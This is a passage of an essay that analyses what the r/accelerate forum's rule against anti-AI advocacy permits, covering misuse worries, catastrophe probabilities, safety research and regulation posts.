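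Members also seem to be allowed to worry about misuse, such as criminals using AI for fraud. It is less clear which remedies they may propose. Better fraud detection would not slow AI down and might even need more of it. Keeping a powerful model from the public would delay its use, and a moderator could reasonably call that deceleration.

A stated probability of catastrophe is harder to classify, because people who make the same prediction can want opposite things. Of two members who put the chance of disaster at 10%, one might want AI to stop and the other might want it to speed up, in the belief that it will save more lives than it endangers. The second member is an accelerationist, but a moderator might still treat a high enough number as an anti-AI opinion, so someone who says 90% would run a greater risk of exclusion than someone who says 2%.

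The rules probably allow support for safety research, since research into making AI reliable doesn't require anyone to slow down. Supporting it also doesn't make someone a doomer. In the survey of AI experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. Someone with both views could want more safety research and fit in well on r/accelerate. It is less clear whether the rules allow a demand that companies finish certain research before they release their next model, because that makes safety research a condition of progress.

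Whether the rule excludes a post about AI regulation can depend on a single sentence. Suppose a bill would require companies to get government approval before releasing their most advanced models. A member who posts a news story about the bill or predicts that it will pass is not advocating anything, and a forum that wants to fight such bills needs to hear about them. If the member adds that Congress should pass the bill, the post advocates something that would probably delay new models, and the rule probably excludes it. The member could reply that a clear approval process would speed up AI in the long run by winning public trust. That would be an accelerationist argument for regulation, and it is unclear from the rule's visible wording whether it is acceptable.

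On this reading, members can discuss most of the facts about AI risk, but they can't argue for one of the main conclusions people draw from them. A member could post evidence that a company's new model would help terrorists make a biological weapon, and add that defenses against the weapon are two years away. The member would risk a ban for concluding that the company should wait two years to release the model, but not for concluding that it should release the model anyway.
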